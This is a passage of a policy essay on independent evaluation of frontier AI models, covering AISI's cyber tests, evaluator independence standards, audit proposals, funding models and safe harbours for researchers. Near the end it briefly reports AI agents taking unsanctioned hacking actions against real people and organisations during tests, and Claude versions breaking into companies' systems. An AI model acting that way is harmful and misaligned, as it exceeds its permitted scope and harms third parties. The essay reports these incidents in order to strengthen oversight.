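AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That fairly describes the models' ability, since a larger budget or a human helper might have improved the results. But it would be wrong to treat them as a floor for attacks on real companies, because several test conditions made the attack easier. An official at the National Cyber Security Centre likewise warned against reading the results as proof that AI can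 reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

News reports included some of the conditions and omitted others. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* used the fastest run in its headline, though the article added that a typical run took about 15 hours. It also reported that the models had no guardrails, but it did not mention the setup error.

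The institute doesn't have complete freedom over its questions. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A parent or a job applicant might have preferred that it did. The institute has since still published work on some subjects outside national security, including whether chatbots misinform voters and how the wording of a question makes a model more likely to flatter the user.

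AISI depends on developers for access. GPT-6.2 Astra runs on OpenAI's computers, so AISI would almost certainly have needed OpenAI's cooperation to test it without safeguards. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already held back the latest version of its Mythos model without explaining why. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

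Access had resumed by October. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident this would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A month without access matters more for a test that has to finish before a model's release than for a yearly study.

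AISI has more independence with models that anyone can download. It has compared the hacking skills of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models, and neither Chinese developer could have stopped the comparison. Britain could also require developers of closed models to give AISI access. It has no dedicated AI law, but Narayan has said ministers would consider one if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

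Governments are also trying to make their tests comparable. AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are public bodies from nine countries and the EU. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, released in July 2026, is the network's first shared guidance for outside evaluators. Shared methods make institutes' results easier to compare, but they don't help an institute that has no model to test.

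### The evaluators' own terms

Evaluators could set conditions themselves and turn down work that doesn't meet them. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, publishes a standard called AEF-1 for this purpose. An evaluator completes a checklist that covers, for example, whether the developer controlled its organisation or finances and whether it disclosed conflicts of interest. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun using the standard.

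A standard like this mostly protects method and publication. It also lets readers see where an evaluation fell short of the standard, but it can't make a developer agree to better terms. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, accepted far fewer days with GPT-6 Astra than the standard says evaluators often need.

On 18 September 2026, as several AI company leaders were calling for outsiders to be embedded in their firms, the forum published an open letter on what that should involve. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of several evaluation organisations. It sets five conditions:

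1. Evaluators must be meaningfully independent, with full editorial control and no other significant business with AI companies.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should survive such findings.
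5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The third condition would allow a company to redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic could still have withheld the methods behind its faster research for a while, but it would have had to justify each redaction under one of these categories. "Intellectual property" is broad enough to cover many redactions. OpenAI's agreements two months later fell well short of the fifth condition.

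The five conditions don't specify who should write the question. The letter does call for evaluations to cover models, serious incidents and the company's own practices, and for evaluators to be free to choose reasonable methods. But a company could meet all five conditions and still ask each organisation about something the company expected to do well on. A sixth condition could let evaluators add a question of their own, or at least publish any questions they proposed that the company rejected. OpenAI voluntarily did a little of this in its footnote about METR's narrower scope.

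### Bak-Coleman's criticism

Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the evaluators' independence is overstated. In a November 2026 blog post, he argued that billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between jobs tie the forum's members closely to the AI industry. People involved in the project replied by pointing him to AEF-1. On 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026) answered in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard was full of loopholes.

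His clearest example is the checklist question of whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about recent ties too, and one that Bak-Coleman cites asks about the previous 48 months. He reports that one evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. His source is METR's own disclosures page, so readers could still learn of the conflict.

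He also points out that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a rival's money would push an evaluator towards harshness, whereas the usual problem is leniency.

The forum's standard would be better if it closed the first loophole Bak-Coleman describes, which would take only an extra line on a form. The forum could fairly say that its standard is called a minimum, and that a ban on hiring anyone who had recently worked at an AI company would exclude many of the few people qualified to do this work, but closing the loophole doesn't require a ban.

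His criticism that no checklist can remove the incentive created by future access is harder to answer. An evaluator who wants to be invited to test the next model has a reason to be gentle with this one, whatever she discloses. In Gujarat, randomly assigning auditors weakened that incentive because a plant could not drop its auditor. Disclosure alone has not removed the problem in medicine, where sponsored studies still favour their sponsors even though most trial reports already disclose their funding.

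### Auditors who may widen the scope

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for regular audits. Outside auditors would check AI companies' safety and security claims, with deep access to the companies' private information. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. The last category would cover the question from the teenager's parent, which current outside tests of new models mostly leave out.

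The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited access, with heavy reliance on what the company says | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a wider look at the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and wider coverage of the company | Not yet feasible |
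| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Accountants treat assurance and scope separately, but in this scheme they rise together, because a higher level requires auditors to examine more of the company and trust it less. That should make it harder for a company to reach a high level by excluding its worst records. Readers might still mistake AAL-1 for a mark of quality, when it describes roughly what good evaluators already do.

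Under the proposal, auditors could "adjust scope as issues emerge" and define their own criteria instead of having to accept the company's. If such a rule had covered METR's work at OpenAI, METR could have followed a strange result in the one training run it was examining to incidents elsewhere in the company. Auditors would follow a standard process, which would limit how far they could expand the scope.

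The right to widen an audit is useful only if there is money for the extra work. Suppose a developer pays a fixed fee for 100 days of work, and on day 60 the auditor finds signs of a problem that would take another 50 days to investigate. She can drop part of the original plan, do the extra work at a loss or ask the developer to pay for further investigation of itself. Brundage and colleagues recognise the general problem and call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a public-interest body to oversee the auditors.

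Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Those organisations could gain from a rule requiring more audits. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs a nonprofit set up to promote such audits. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but someone without a stake in the work should help decide how many audits companies need.

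### Who would run a shared fund

Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they assess. They argue that small evaluation organisations are especially vulnerable if they depend on contracts from one AI company. Their model is the German TÜV system of safety inspection. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect steam boilers, and it grew into a network that now checks cars and medical devices.

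The Gujarat experiment is encouraging on this point because a central pool paid the auditors. But the researchers raised that money themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether companies would accept a levy. It does suggest that honest work costs more, since the pool paid 45,000 rupees an audit, nearly twice what factories had been paying.

A pooled fund changes who sets the question only if the people who run it also write the terms of reference. Suppose five developers each pay £4 million a year into a fund and each gets a seat on its board. No single company could cut off a critical evaluator's funding, but all five might agree never to fund a study of, say, how chatbots affect children. A board with seats for regulators, researchers and users would be more likely to pay for that study. It would probably also receive far more proposals than it could afford, as officials do when they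 ask everybody what a government evaluation should cover.

### Testing without permission

A researcher who doesn't ask for permission has the most control over the question. She can open an ordinary account and test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone who says he is 14. But provoking harmful answers may break the terms of use, and the company could close her account or threaten to sue.

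Software security researchers have partly solved this problem. Many companies promise not to pursue people who report flaws responsibly, and some pay them. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for similar "safe harbours" for people who test AI. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which co-organised the workshop, complained there that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports that Deborah Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, listed a lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face.

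A safe harbour costs little public money, but it has to exclude people who use research as an excuse. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting only good-faith work that follows established practice. Conditions that are too loose let someone caught asking a company's model for help with a weapon claim to have been testing the model, while conditions that are too strict give the developer back some control, for example by letting it decide who counts as a researcher.

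Legal protection also doesn't give researchers access to anything the company keeps private. A researcher with an ordinary account could not have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring or measured how fast Anthropic's unreleased models were improving. But she could have answered many of the questions about everyday harm that the assessments made with inside access left out.

### Three objections

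One objection to letting governments set the question is that they have interests too. When the British government narrowed AISI's remit, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help Britain's economy grow. Senior US officials have reportedly discussed taking government stakes in major AI companies, which would create a conflict of interest if the same government licensed those companies' auditors. A government can also withhold models from a foreign institute for reasons unconnected to safety. These problems are a stronger reason to have more than one body setting questions, preferably in more than one country, than to leave the choice to developers, who have a more direct interest in the answer.

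A scope written into law also goes out of date. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A law requiring that test would already need amending. Gujarat's list of pollutants goes out of date more slowly, since sulphur dioxide is as harmful now as it was in 1996.

Legislators can avoid much of this problem by fixing the topic in law and leaving the test to someone who can change it quickly. For example, a law could require an outside evaluation of whether a model can break into a well-defended network, while an institute revised the test network every few months. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI already plans a harder version of its simulation with two starting points, one inside the network and one outside. Brundage and colleagues also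 propose stating the conditions under which each audit finding is valid, so that a finding would lapse if, for example, the company changed the model.

The security objection is the most serious, because AISI itself has had an accident. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through other people's software. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests and says work remains. Every extra organisation that holds a dangerous model without safeguards is another place where this could happen or somebody could steal the model.

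Developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic revealed that versions of Claude had broken into three companies' systems during its own security testing. Such tests carry this risk whoever runs them, so it makes sense to limit them to a few well-protected sites and to require the same precautions of developers and outsiders. AISI, for example, ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off. But an evaluator can read incident records, interview staff or examine a survey without holding a copy of the model, so security gives a developer little reason to decide what she may ask about them.
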